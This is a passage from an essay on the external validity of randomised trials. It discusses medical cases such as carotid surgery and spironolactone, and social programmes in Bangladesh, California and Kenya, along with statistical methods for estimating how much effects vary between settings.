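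One reason for that caution comes from carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, divided the hospitals in a European trial of the operation by how quickly patients entered the trial after their last symptoms. Among patients with severe narrowing, surgery in the fast hospitals lowered the five-year risk of stroke on the affected side, or of stroke or death from the operation, by 19.9 percentage points. In the slow hospitals, where the typical delay was more than 50 days, it lowered the risk by only 7.6 points.

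Patients who did not have surgery had almost the same risk in both groups of hospitals: 25 of 106 had one of these events in the fast hospitals, and 25 of 113 in the slow ones. According to the raw counts, surgery cut the risk by about 79 per cent in the fast hospitals and 35 per cent in the slow ones. A doctor who adjusted only for baseline risk would have missed this difference. Its size is uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slow hospitals runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 17.1. But there is a medical reason to expect a difference, because surgery has only a short time to prevent a stroke.

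### Fuller's objection to "simple extrapolation"

The philosopher Jonathan Fuller calls the default rule "simple extrapolation" and argues that it depends on a myth and a fallacy. The myth is that the relative risk is a "golden ratio" that some mathematical or theoretical property keeps constant across populations. The fallacy is to conclude that an effect carries over because nobody has evidence that it doesn't. A lack of evidence is a good reason for that conclusion only if somebody has looked for differences and would probably have found any that existed.

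Fuller compares unknown differences between a trial and its target to unknown confounders, the unmeasured causes that can distort a comparison between groups. Doctors want random assignment because they don't trust themselves to list every such cause. They are inconsistent if they then assume that the causes they can't list are distributed the same way in the trial and in their own clinic.

He also uses decision theory to show that a small doubt can sometimes change the right decision. The invented fatal reaction illustrates this if we assume that the drug's benefit either carries over in full or disappears. For a patient with a 10 per cent baseline risk, treatment raises survival by 2 percentage points if the benefit carries over and lowers it by half a point if it doesn't, so treatment is worthwhile if the chance that the benefit carries over is above 20 per cent. For a patient with a 2.5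 per cent baseline risk, the possible gain is only an eighth of a point, so the chance has to be above 80 per cent. A doubt well short of a "compelling reason" could therefore be enough to rule out treating the second patient.

Fuller's argument shows that the rule has no general justification, but it doesn't show that the rule usually gives the wrong answer. A doctor who withholds a drug also assumes something about its effect on her patient. How much she should worry depends on how much trials differ from ordinary practice.

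### How trials select patients and surgeons

Peter Rothwell, a neurologist who worked on the carotid surgery data, argues that much of the selection happens before anyone applies a trial's entry criteria. He describes a typical trial of a blood pressure drug in a hospital clinic. Fewer than 10 per cent of people with high blood pressure attend such clinics. Only one of the clinic's ten doctors takes part, and he mainly sees young patients whose blood pressure has not responded to other drugs.

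The entry criteria narrow the group further. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, cites a review of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients, more than 60 per cent of which excluded people over 75, although over half of all heart attacks happen in that age group. Some investigators also give everybody the drug before randomisation and drop those who do badly. Two trials of the heart drug carvedilol excluded 6 and 9 per cent of eligible patients in this way, after adverse events that were sometimes fatal. Complication rates in the randomised part of both trials were much lower.

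Trials can be just as selective about doctors. An American trial of carotid surgery for people without symptoms, known as ACAS, rejected 40 per cent of the surgeons who applied and later barred others whose patients did badly. Surgery lowered the five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points. Rothwell compared the risks of the operation in ACAS with those in studies that surgeons published over the following years:

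| | ACAS | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death from the operation | 0.14% | 1.11% |
| Stroke or death from the operation | 1.50% | 4.30% |

The difference in deaths is less certain than it looks, because only one of the 724 ACAS patients in the comparison died. The figures for stroke or death are based on more events. If everything else stayed the same, the extra 2.8 points of risk would cancel more than half of the 5-point benefit.

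A doctor cannot always deal with these problems by comparing her patient with the table of participants' characteristics in the trial report, because the table can miss differences that affect outcomes. Rothwell gives an example from the European trial, in which 62 patients randomly assigned to surgery never had the operation because their doctors thought them too frail. Their recorded characteristics were similar to those of the patients assigned to medical treatment, but 52 per cent of them had a stroke or died within five years, compared with 27 per cent of the medical group.

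Patients in two trials of warfarin for stroke prevention looked broadly similar, except that one group had atrial fibrillation and the other had a normal heart rhythm. Doctors would not have expected this difference to affect the drug's safety. But bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in patients with a normal rhythm, even after adjustment for recorded differences. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.4 to 250, but even a 2.4-fold increase would matter to a patient.

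Rothwell doesn't conclude that doctors should prefer studies of routine care. In the European trial, a non-randomised comparison of the patients who had surgery with the 62 who were too frail for it would have made surgery appear to cut the odds of stroke or death by more than half. The randomised comparison showed no overall benefit across all degrees of narrowing. Selective recruitment is also common but not inevitable. Rothwell cites an Italian trial of clot-dissolving treatment that enrolled 90 per cent of the heart attack patients who arrived within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason to avoid the drug.

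### Spironolactone in the trial and in Ontario

Spironolactone blocks the hormone aldosterone, which contributes to heart failure. It also makes the kidneys remove less potassium, as do ACE inhibitors, which are standard drugs for heart failure. Taking both can cause hyperkalaemia, an excess of potassium in the blood that can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill.

Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*, tested spironolactone in 1,663 people with severe heart failure who were already receiving standard treatment, usually including an ACE inhibitor. In this trial, the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), 822 patients were randomly assigned to 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. Follow-up averaged two years, according to the American College of Cardiology's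 *Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2014).

The investigators stopped the trial early. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review, reports that spironolactone cut the risk of death by 30 per cent. Severe hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 patients on the drug (2 per cent) and 10 on placebo (1 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. NHS Scotland calculates that doctors had to treat nine patients for two years to prevent one death, or about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients. On these figures, the benefit was far larger than the harm.

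The investigators had taken precautions against hyperkalaemia. According to Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, part of the drug's prescribing information, they excluded people who already had high potassium or whose blood tests showed poor kidney function. They also tested participants' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that.

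In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues examined what happened when doctors in Ontario began to prescribe spironolactone more widely. They linked prescription and hospital records from 1994 to 2001 for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or older. The table gives their results for patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure.

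| Rate per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Prescriptions rose immediately after RALES was published. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more hyperkalaemia admissions (95 per cent confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more hospital deaths (27 to 120) than earlier trends would have predicted. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure.

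This was not a randomised comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the rise, but the timing and the drug's known effect on potassium make spironolactone the most likely cause. The finding about deaths from all causes is weaker evidence against the drug. If the prescription rate is roughly the share of patients taking spironolactone, about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking it by 2001. Even if each had benefited as much as the RALES participants, there would have been only about 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients over two years, which would be hard to detect among elderly people with heart failure.

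A likely explanation is that Ontario's doctors treated different patients and checked them less closely. The mean age in RALES was 65, and everyone in the Ontario study was older than that. In an American study cited in *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, 31 per cent of the patients had potassium or kidney test results that would have kept them out of RALES. The British medicines regulator's *Spironolactone and renin angiotensin system drugs in heart failure* also attributes the Ontario result to differences between the trial and routine practice.

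In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues found a different result in Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital with heart failure, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001. Over the same period, the rate of serious hyperkalaemia in outpatient tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia remained very rare, with two in the last quarter of 2001. The number of potassium tests on patients taking the drug roughly doubled, and Wei and colleagues think this careful monitoring kept them safe.

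One online response to *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010) disputes that explanation. It points out that Wei and colleagues included younger patients and did not adjust for other risk factors. It also suggests that general practitioners ordered more tests because the government began to pay for them in 2004, but that can't explain the doubling, which had happened by 2001. The other criticisms are fair, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one region and did not adjust for those risk factors. Their results therefore suggest that Ontario's experience was avoidable, but don't prove that monitoring made the difference.

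According to the response, 76 per cent of the Tayside heart failure patients who developed serious hyperkalaemia already had poor kidney function. RALES had excluded such patients, and because the drug affects potassium, doctors had a compelling reason not to assume that such patients would do as well as the trial's participants. In these cases, the default rule would have worked if doctors had followed it carefully. The rule offers less protection to a patient who meets every entry criterion but attends a clinic that doesn't test her blood, because Guyatt and colleagues tell the doctor to compare the patient with the trial's participants but say nothing about comparing the clinics.

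### Why the rule is safer for drugs than for social programmes

Defenders of the rule can appeal to shared biology. Spironolactone blocks the same hormone in Ontario, in Tayside and in the RALES hospitals. Many of the support factors for a drug are parts of the body that almost every patient has, so a doctor can often take them for granted. Rothwell, despite his warnings, says that the benefits of lowering blood pressure in people with chronic uncontrolled hypertension apply to most patients and settings. He also expects trials done in one country to usually apply in others. These are an experienced doctor's judgements, not counts of how often results carry over, and he says that the little systematic evidence available confirms that trials often lack external validity.

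Too much caution also harms patients. Doctors prescribed warfarin too rarely, especially to people over 75, because they doubted that the trials applied to ordinary practice. People over 75 make up more than 70 per cent of patients with the relevant type of atrial fibrillation, and they have the highest risk of stroke without treatment. The doubts had some basis, since complications were much more common in routine practice than in the trials. But for a patient with a high baseline risk, the benefit may still outweigh the harm.

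Biology doesn't always justify assuming that a trial result applies. The BCG vaccine against tuberculosis works well in northern countries but progressively less well towards the equator. A drug can also do what doctors expect in the body and still harm the patient. Guyatt and colleagues describe three drugs that suppressed abnormal heartbeats after a heart attack but increased deaths. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe four difficulties that they say people often overlook when relying on knowledge of how a treatment works.

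Social programmes usually have less in common across settings than drug treatments do. Two tutoring programmes with the same name may differ in what the tutors do, whereas tablets of a drug can be almost identical. The effect of tutoring also depends on the decisions of pupils, parents and schools, which are shaped by local customs and institutions.

Medicine also depends on organisation, and several of the failures in this section were organisational. The carotid operation was less useful where patients waited longer, and more dangerous where surgeons were chosen less carefully. Spironolactone probably did more harm where doctors did not monitor potassium closely. A doctor can therefore rely on the default rule more safely for a simple drug than for an operation or a drug that needs regular blood tests. For those, she also has to check that her hospital can do what the trial's hospitals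 did.

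## What happened when tested programmes were moved or enlarged?

Organisation matters even more in a public programme than in a hospital, because the programme consists largely of what its staff do and how people respond to them. In three well-known cases, governments copied or expanded programmes that had done well elsewhere and got worse results. The programmes concerned child nutrition in India and Bangladesh, class sizes in two American states, and temporary teachers in Kenya.

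### Child nutrition in Tamil Nadu

In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a nutrition project with money from the World Bank. Its planners believed that most malnutrition came from the way families fed and cared for small children, not only from a lack of food. The project eventually ran about 9,000 village centres, each serving about 1,500 people. A local woman at each centre weighed children aged 6 to 36 months every month and advised their mothers. Among the children, she gave extra food only to those who were severely malnourished or not gaining enough weight, and they ate it at the centre. A limited number of pregnant and nursing women also received extra food.

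According to the World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report, India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994), the evaluators of this project took a random sample of centres and compared the records of children enrolled in different years between 1982 and 1990. Nobody assigned villages to the project by chance, and the evaluators acknowledged that there were "no pure control areas". Philosophers nevertheless often discuss the project alongside randomised trials, and some accounts call the evidence for it randomised.

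In the districts where the project started in 1982, the share of children weighing less than 75 per cent of a reference weight for their age fell from 67 to 51 per cent by 1990. After looking at trends in other districts and in India as a whole, and allowing for rising incomes, the evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of this fall to the project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

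That estimate is rough. In a separate government survey, malnutrition fell by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points a year in three districts without the project, and by 0.8 to 2.0 points a year in five areas with it. The simple averages are 0.7 and 1.4 points, so the project areas did better, but the ranges overlap. If the project areas would otherwise have improved by 0.7 points a year, nutrition programmes account for about half of the fall, which is the bottom of the evaluators' range.

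The World Bank evaluators thought the project had succeeded because its managers took great care over details. Workers received 60 days of training before they started and two more days every two months, and the project had one supervisor for every ten workers. The Bank's own staff spent an average of 34 working weeks a year supervising the project, more than twice what was usual by 1994.

### The copy in Bangladesh

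The World Bank approved a similar project for Bangladesh in 1995. It copied the monthly weighing, the advice to mothers and the extra food for selected children and pregnant women. The economist Howard White assessed the project for the Bank's evaluation department in *Project Performance Assessment Report, Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005). He agreed with the charity Save the Children that the Bank had followed a "blueprint" from Tamil Nadu and made little effort to adapt it.

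Some people had raised doubts before the project began. A World Bank study in 1985 had described malnutrition in Bangladesh as "essentially a poverty and rural employment generation problem". British aid officials wanted to understand the causes of malnutrition better before anyone designed a large programme, and the Bangladeshi government suggested a smaller pilot. The Bank responded with a publicity campaign that included a video and visits to Tamil Nadu for officials. It also cut the planned coverage from 70 of the country's 480 sub-districts to 40, though the project eventually reached 59.

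Over 90 per cent of young children in the project areas attended at least some weighing sessions. But several teams compared nutrition in these areas with that elsewhere and found little difference. The University of Dhaka and Tufts University carried out the official evaluation, with surveys before, during and after the project. Save the Children ran its own survey, the planning ministry commissioned another, and White's department reanalysed the data with a better-matched comparison group.

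| Study | Severe malnutrition | Moderate malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Official evaluation, 1996 to 2003 | Fell by 61% in project areas | Rose by 21% in project areas |
| Save the Children, 2002 | 11% in project areas, 12% elsewhere | 35% in project areas, 36% elsewhere |
| Planning ministry, 2004 | 14% in both | 13% in both |
| White's department, final survey | 0.2 points lower in project areas | 1.2 points lower in project areas |

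Severe malnutrition fell by 61 per cent in the project areas, but it also fell in the official evaluation's comparison areas. The difference between the two groups of areas was statistically significant only at the project's halfway point. Pregnant women in the project areas gained more weight by the end of the project, as its planners had hoped, but so did those in the comparison areas.

### How badly did the Bangladesh project fail?

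The World Bank's own staff disagreed about the project's outcome. Those who had managed the project rated it "satisfactory", relying on monitoring records that showed large reductions in severe malnutrition. White's department rated it "moderately unsatisfactory". By then the Bank had already begun a national successor, which it had decided on before anyone had thoroughly evaluated the first project. The argument continued in the journal *Health Policy and Planning*, which published White's *Comment on Contributions Regarding the Impact of the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005).

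The studies that used comparison areas disagree less than the official ratings suggest. Some found no effect on malnutrition by the end of the project, and White's department found a very small one. The Bank's full study of child health in Bangladesh, *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, concluded that the project had played "a small role, if any" in the country's progress on nutrition. None of these studies was a randomised trial. A later article, *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007), compared changes over time in project areas with changes in statistically matched areas elsewhere. This design is stronger than the one used in Tamil Nadu, but it can still miss differences that nobody measured.

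The project fell far short of its targets, but it helped some of the people who needed it most. White's department found that the extra food helped severely malnourished children gain weight, though it did nothing for those with mild malnutrition. It also found fairly large gains in pregnancy weight among destitute and malnourished women.

### What went wrong in Bangladesh

World Bank investigators found problems at almost every stage. First, the food often went to the wrong people. About 70 per cent of the children who qualified for it did not receive it, partly because the village workers had trouble reading the growth charts. When investigators tested ten workers on four sample charts, none of the workers recognised the one showing normal growth.

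Families also used the food in ways the planners had not intended. At least half of the women and a quarter of the children ate it at home, although the project's rules required them to eat it at feeding sessions. Nearly a third of the women shared theirs. Many of the others said they ate no more than usual during pregnancy, which suggests the project's food replaced their ordinary meals.

The advice also had problems. More than a third of the women whose children received food had never discussed nutrition with the village worker or attended a meeting about it. Women in project areas knew more about nutrition than women elsewhere, but many couldn't or didn't act on that knowledge. For example, 94 per cent said that a pregnant woman should avoid hard work, but only 53 per cent had avoided it themselves.

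The best-known explanation, which Cartwright and Hardie use, is that the project taught the wrong person. White points out that men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and that a woman who lives with her mother-in-law is not in charge of the household's women. In conservative areas, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part in the project. The planners had given little thought to husbands and mothers-in-law. Their main design document mentions each only once, compared with 35 times for mothers.

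Cartwright uses the case to show how two countries can share a causal principle even when a programme works in only one of them. She supposes that the planners expected children to be better nourished if their mothers knew more about nutrition and the project supplied food. She proposes a more abstract principle, that children will be better nourished if they actually get extra food and if the people who buy it and hand it out know about nutrition and put the child's interests first. On her account, the Tamil Nadu project met these conditions, but the Bangladesh project often did not, because families gave the child's usual share to somebody else and mothers did not control the food.

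This illustrates Cartwright's argument well, but the mothers-in-law have become more important in the retelling. White, whom she quotes, wrote that only "a sizeable minority" of women live with their mothers-in-law. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, wrote that mothers-in-law "are usually in charge of food distribution" in the Bangladeshi populations.

White's department also used statistical analysis and interviews to try to find out why women didn't follow the advice. The main reason was a shortage of time and money. Women with farm work or several children found it hard to rest, and poor women found it hard to eat more. Mothers-in-law also had some influence, though the project seems to have reduced their influence over breastfeeding. White's assessment concludes that the results were disappointing mainly because the project was poorly implemented, especially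 in training the village workers, and because mothers lacked resources.

His team's summary for the British government, *Maintaining Momentum Towards the MDGs* (White, Blöndal and colleagues, 2005), had a different emphasis. It listed the excessive focus on mothers first among the failures. But the team also calculated that simply giving food to families with children would have improved nutrition more and saved lives at half the cost. This fits the view that poverty was a larger obstacle than ignorance or household authority.

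Explaining why the two projects had different results also requires evidence from Tamil Nadu, where evaluators did not examine who controlled food in the household. They believed that families shared little of the extra food, but they had hardly any direct data and inferred this mainly from children eating at the centres. The difference in training has better support, because evaluators looked at workers' performance in both places. Even so, White based the conclusion that implementation in Bangladesh was weak partly on the success of a similar approach in Tamil Nadu.

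Differences in how the projects were evaluated may also explain part of the contrast. In Bangladesh, severe malnutrition fell by more than half in the project areas, but the comparison areas showed that most of this fall would have happened anyway. Without that comparison, the project would probably have been judged a great success. The Tamil Nadu evaluators had no comparison areas of similar quality, so their project may have achieved less than they thought.

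### Class sizes in Tennessee and California

The evidence for smaller classes in Tennessee came from a randomised trial, the Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio project (STAR), which began in 1985 in 79 schools and followed children from kindergarten to the end of third grade. Within each school, children and teachers were randomly assigned to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, ordinary classes of 22 to 25, or ordinary classes with a full-time teaching assistant.

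In *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (1999), the economist Alan Krueger estimated that pupils in small classes scored about 4 percentile points higher after their first year, and that their lead grew by about one point in each later year. Poor and minority children gained more than others, and teaching assistants made little difference. Some pupils changed class or left the trial, but Krueger concluded that this did not explain the results.

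In the summer of 1996, California offered its schools extra money for every pupil in the first four years of school who was in a class of no more than 20. Classes at that level averaged nearly 30 pupils, and most districts began hiring within weeks. California was copying the idea of smaller classes from Tennessee's STAR trial, but a class of 20 was closer in size to the trial's ordinary classes than to its small ones.

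California's programme was also much larger than Tennessee's. If a school has 60 pupils in two classes of 30 and cuts the limit to 20, it needs three teachers instead of two. Tennessee had needed extra teachers for only part of each year group in 79 schools, but California needed more than 25,000 within a few years. The share of teachers in these year groups without full credentials rose from about 2 per cent before the reform to about 12 per cent two years later. In the schools with the most low-income pupils, it rose to about a fifth.

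Schools also ran out of rooms. STAR had accepted only schools large enough to run all three kinds of class. California made its offer to every district, and many crowded schools put new classes in libraries, computer rooms, music rooms or portable buildings. These changes could have harmed pupils' education in ways not reflected in class size.

It is hard to tell what the reform achieved overall. California's new statewide test started only in 1998, when most of the youngest pupils were already in smaller classes, so there was no statewide baseline. A group of research organisations that evaluated the reform for the state found that scores had risen, but could not link the rise to the number of years pupils had spent in smaller classes.

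In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009), Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin tried to separate the effect of smaller classes from the effect of the new teachers. They used differences in class size between schools and years that arose from the reform and from changes in enrolment. They estimated that cutting a class by ten pupils raised mathematics scores by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary, and reading scores by less. Inexperienced and uncertified teachers reduced these gains, especially in schools with many disadvantaged pupils. In an earlier version, they concluded that the decline in teaching had cancelled the whole benefit in some schools with mainly Black pupils.

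An invented example gives a rough idea of how much the new teachers could explain. Suppose a smaller class raises a pupil's score by 4 points and an untrained beginner lowers it by 5. A pupil who gets both loses a point. But if the share of pupils taught by such beginners rises by 10 percentage points, the average gain falls only from 4 points to 3.5, and a rise of 20 percentage points still leaves a gain of 3. The average gain would disappear only if teaching also got worse in many other classes. This might happen if, for example, experienced teachers left poor schools for new jobs in richer ones.

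Smaller classes still appear to have helped pupils in California, though the new teachers probably reduced the benefit, so California is a weaker example of failure than people sometimes suggest. This explanation has better evidence than the one for Bangladesh, because Jepsen and Rivkin measured both effects within California. But they did not assign teachers or class sizes at random, so a school that hired many beginners may have had other problems that also lowered its scores.

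### Contract teachers in Kenya

In 2005 a charity in western Kenya gave randomly selected primary schools money so that parents and school committees could hire an extra teacher for the youngest pupils. These teachers earned about a quarter of the usual pay, and the school could refuse to renew their one-year contracts if they did poor work. Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer described the results in *School Governance, Teacher Incentives, and Pupil–Teacher Ratios* (2015). Pupils randomly assigned to a contract teacher learned more than pupils in comparison schools. Those who stayed with the regular teachers did not improve significantly, although their average class size had fallen from 82 to 44.

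Smaller classes therefore can't have been enough on their own. The contract teachers were absent less often and had a reason to work hard because they might lose their jobs. Some of the regular teachers responded to the extra help by doing less.

A few years later the Kenyan government decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) used this expansion to test whether it mattered who ran the programme. They randomly assigned 192 schools from all parts of the country to three equal groups. The charity World Vision ran the programme in 64 schools, the government ran it in another 64, and the remaining 64 were a comparison group. World Vision and the government offered teachers identical contracts.

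Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and did not rise in the government's. Schools were randomly assigned to the two organisations, so differences between the schools are unlikely to explain the gap. The charity's programme also worked in parts of Kenya far from the original trial, so the move to new regions was not the main problem. If Bold and colleagues had tested only the charity's version, they could have reported that the programme worked throughout Kenya, and the government might have expected the same result from its own.

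Bold and colleagues were less certain about why the government's version failed. The teachers' measurable characteristics explained little of the gap between the government's results and the charity's. The government paid salaries later than the charity and monitored schools less often. The national teachers' union also opposed the plan, went to court and later called a strike, and the government eventually agreed to give the contract teachers permanent jobs. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to fear losing her post, even if her written contract says it will end. The researchers found signs that teachers in the two groups understood the same contract differently.

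Nobody randomly assigned late salaries, monitoring visits or the teachers' beliefs about the union, so the trial can't show how much each mattered. It provides strong evidence that results depended on who ran the programme, and weaker evidence about why. It also tested only one government, during one political dispute. A government that paid on time and had an agreement with the union might have done as well as the charity.

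The programme's scale also partly explains the union's reaction. A few hundred temporary teachers employed by a charity are little threat to a national union, but 18,000 on the government's payroll could change the terms of employment for the whole profession. Even a well-run small trial would not have revealed this problem.

### How prices can reverse an effect

Prices can change when a programme grows, even if it is run just as well as before. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of a new way of using fertiliser that increases farmers' cocoa harvests. In a small trial, the farmers who use it sell more cocoa at the going price and earn more than the comparison group. If all cocoa farmers use it, they produce much more cocoa and the price drops. Buyers do not buy much more cocoa when it gets cheaper, at least in the short run, so farmers may end up earning less than before.

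Suppose, for example, that each farmer grows 100 kg of cocoa and sells it at $2 a kilogram. The new method raises the harvest by 20 per cent and costs nothing. Suppose also that each 1 per cent fall in price raises the amount people buy by half a per cent. If every farmer adopts the method, the price has to fall to about $1.39 before buyers will take the larger crop.

| | Price per kg | Income with the new method | Income without it |
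|---|---|---|---|
| A few farmers use the method | $2.00 | $240 | $200 |
| Nearly all farmers use it | $1.39 | $167 | $139 |

In the trial, the method raises a farmer's income from $200 to $240. When nearly everyone uses it, a typical farmer's income falls from $200 to $167. But a farmer who then gives it up earns only $139, so each farmer still has a reason to keep using it.

If researchers ran another trial at this stage, they would again find that farmers who used the method earned 20 per cent more than those who did not. This result would be correct, but it would not show that the method had made cocoa farmers poorer as a group, because the lower price has also reduced the comparison farmers' earnings.

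Farmers' total income falls only if the price drops by a larger proportion than sales increase. If one small district adopts the method and sells its crop on the world market, the price will hardly move, and the trial may be a good guide to the result. Consumers also gain from cheaper cocoa, and some farmers may eventually find better work. Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge that the method could still be worth promoting. They also think the trial would still be useful, because economists could put its estimate of the extra harvest into a model of the cocoa market, though the economists would need other data on how buyers respond to the price.

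Something similar happened with teachers in California. When many schools want to hire at once and can't easily raise salaries, they may have to accept less qualified applicants. A trial in a few schools would not cause a shortage of qualified teachers.

### The trouble with explaining failures afterwards

We can't estimate from these three cases how often programmes fail when governments copy or enlarge them. Writers on external validity discuss them because something went wrong. A programme that worked again in a second country would be a less interesting example, so we may hear less about it. Three failures show that a tested programme doesn't always work elsewhere, but they would be just as easy to find if one programme in ten failed as if nine in ten did.

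Explanations are also easy to find once the result is known. Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh differ in religion, government, income, diet and family customs, and after a failure almost any of these can be made to look decisive. If the Bangladesh project had succeeded, someone might have credited the mothers-in-law, arguing that their authority ensured the whole household followed the advice. An explanation that could explain either result is little help in predicting what will happen in the next country.

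Researchers can test such an explanation by looking for its effects within the target setting. If the mothers-in-law were the main obstacle, the project should have worked much better for women who lived apart from them. White's department made some comparisons of this kind, which suggested that work and poverty mattered more. Researchers can also look at places where the programme succeeded. If mothers there had just as little control over food, a lack of control can't be enough to make the programme fail.

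It also matters when people proposed the explanation. White remarks that the influence of mothers-in-law came to light through reading anthropological literature. Cartwright finds this encouraging because it shows that officials can often find the facts they need if they look. They often can, but that literature describes many customs, and before the project failed it would have been hard to know which of them to worry about. The World Bank's economists, by contrast, had identified poverty as the main cause of malnutrition in Bangladesh ten years before the project began, so they could not have fitted their explanation to its results.

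## How much do effects differ from one setting to another?

An official can't judge from three failures how risky it is to copy a programme. That requires trials of the same kind of programme in many places. Researchers also have to allow for chance, because trials would give different results even if the programme had exactly the same effect everywhere.

### Separating true variation from chance

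The usual tool is a random-effects model, which the statistician Donald Rubin applied to parallel randomised experiments in 1981. The economist Rachael Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, sets it out in two equations. In words, they are:

*effect found in a trial = true effect in that setting + sampling error*

*true effect in that setting = average effect across settings + that setting's departure from the average*

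The between-setting variance is the variance of the true effects across settings. Meager points out that if it were zero, a policymaker could learn as much about microcredit in Ethiopia from a study in Mexico as from one in Ethiopia. If it were very large, she would learn almost nothing about Ethiopia from even an excellent study in Mexico.

Suppose ten districts each run a trial of a tutoring programme. The average effect is 4 points, and the ten results have a variance of 13. Each trial has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 2 points, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 4. Subtracting 4 from 13 leaves a between-setting variance of 9, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

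An analyst can now calculate a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, and a prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in the next district is likely to lie:

*95% prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × √(between-setting variance + squared standard error of the average)*

| | Ten trials | A hundred trials |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 1.8 to 6.2 | 3.3 to 4.7 |
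| 95% prediction interval for the next district | −2.3 to 10.3 | −1.9 to 9.9 |
| Chance that the programme does not help there | 11% | 9% |

After ten trials the average effect is clearly positive, but the next district may still see no gain or a loss. Ninety more trials make the estimate of the average much more precise but barely narrow the prediction interval, because the true effect differs between districts. With only ten trials, the prediction interval should be a little wider than the table shows, because the between-setting variance is uncertain.

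The World Bank economist Berk Özler reviewed studies of cash transfer programmes, which give money to poor families. The programmes all had positive effects on schooling, but the effects varied a great deal, and the range predicted for a new programme included zero. Many of the factors he expected to explain the variation did not.

The model also changes the best estimate for a district that has already run its own trial. In the tutoring example, chance accounts for about 31 per cent (4/13) of the variance. If one district found a gain of 10 points, part of that gain was probably luck. The best estimate of the district's true effect is 31 per cent of the way from 10 points towards the average, or about 8 points.

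A prediction interval applies to a new setting only if nobody could say beforehand whether the effect there should be larger or smaller than in the settings already studied. An official who expects a smaller effect because her district has few suitable tutors can't use the interval as it stands.

### Twenty kinds of development programme

The economist Eva Vivalt collected a large set of evaluation results through AidGrade, a non-profit research organisation she founded, and described them in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*. In a later article, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), she found that effects varied widely. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after she controlled for study size.

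That fits the result of the Kenyan contract-teacher trial, but the programmes Vivalt compared were not assigned to governments or charities at random. Governments may take on harder tasks or serve different people, so her comparison can't establish how much of the difference is due to the implementer. Still, it gives officials a reason to expect less from a government programme than a charity's trial would suggest. Vivalt also found that accounting for study characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation.

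An early draft of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quoted in an online discussion, reported that after a positive and statistically significant result, the next result was also positive and significant only about 32 per cent of the time. It was insignificant 61 per cent of the time and significant but negative 7 per cent.

The 32 per cent is weaker evidence of true variation than it seems. Suppose a programme has the same effect everywhere, and each trial has a one in three chance of detecting it. Then only a third of significant results will be followed by another. The 7 per cent is harder to explain by chance. If the true effect were positive everywhere, sound trials using the usual 5 per cent test would find a significant negative effect less than 2.5 per cent of the time.

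### Microcredit in seven countries

Microcredit programmes make small loans to poor households. Supporters hoped the loans would help people build businesses and escape poverty, while critics feared they would trap borrowers in debt. Meager reanalysed the household data from seven randomised trials, in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The programmes differed in their interest rates, which ranged from 12 to 100 per cent a year, and in whether they lent to groups or individuals.

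She estimated that access to microcredit raised business profits by about $7 every two weeks, after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. This was a small gain compared with average profits of about $95 in the comparison groups, and the 95 per cent interval for the average effect ran from a loss of $3 to a gain of $24.50. For the next comparable site, she estimated a 25 per cent chance that access would reduce profits, a 50 per cent chance of a gain of up to $11, and a 25 per cent chance of a larger gain.

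Meager nevertheless concluded that the trials were "reasonably externally valid". About 60 per cent of the variation in the results was sampling error, on average across several measures and six outcomes. The comparison groups differed greatly in average profits and spending, so the similarity of the effects was not just a result of researchers picking similar places.

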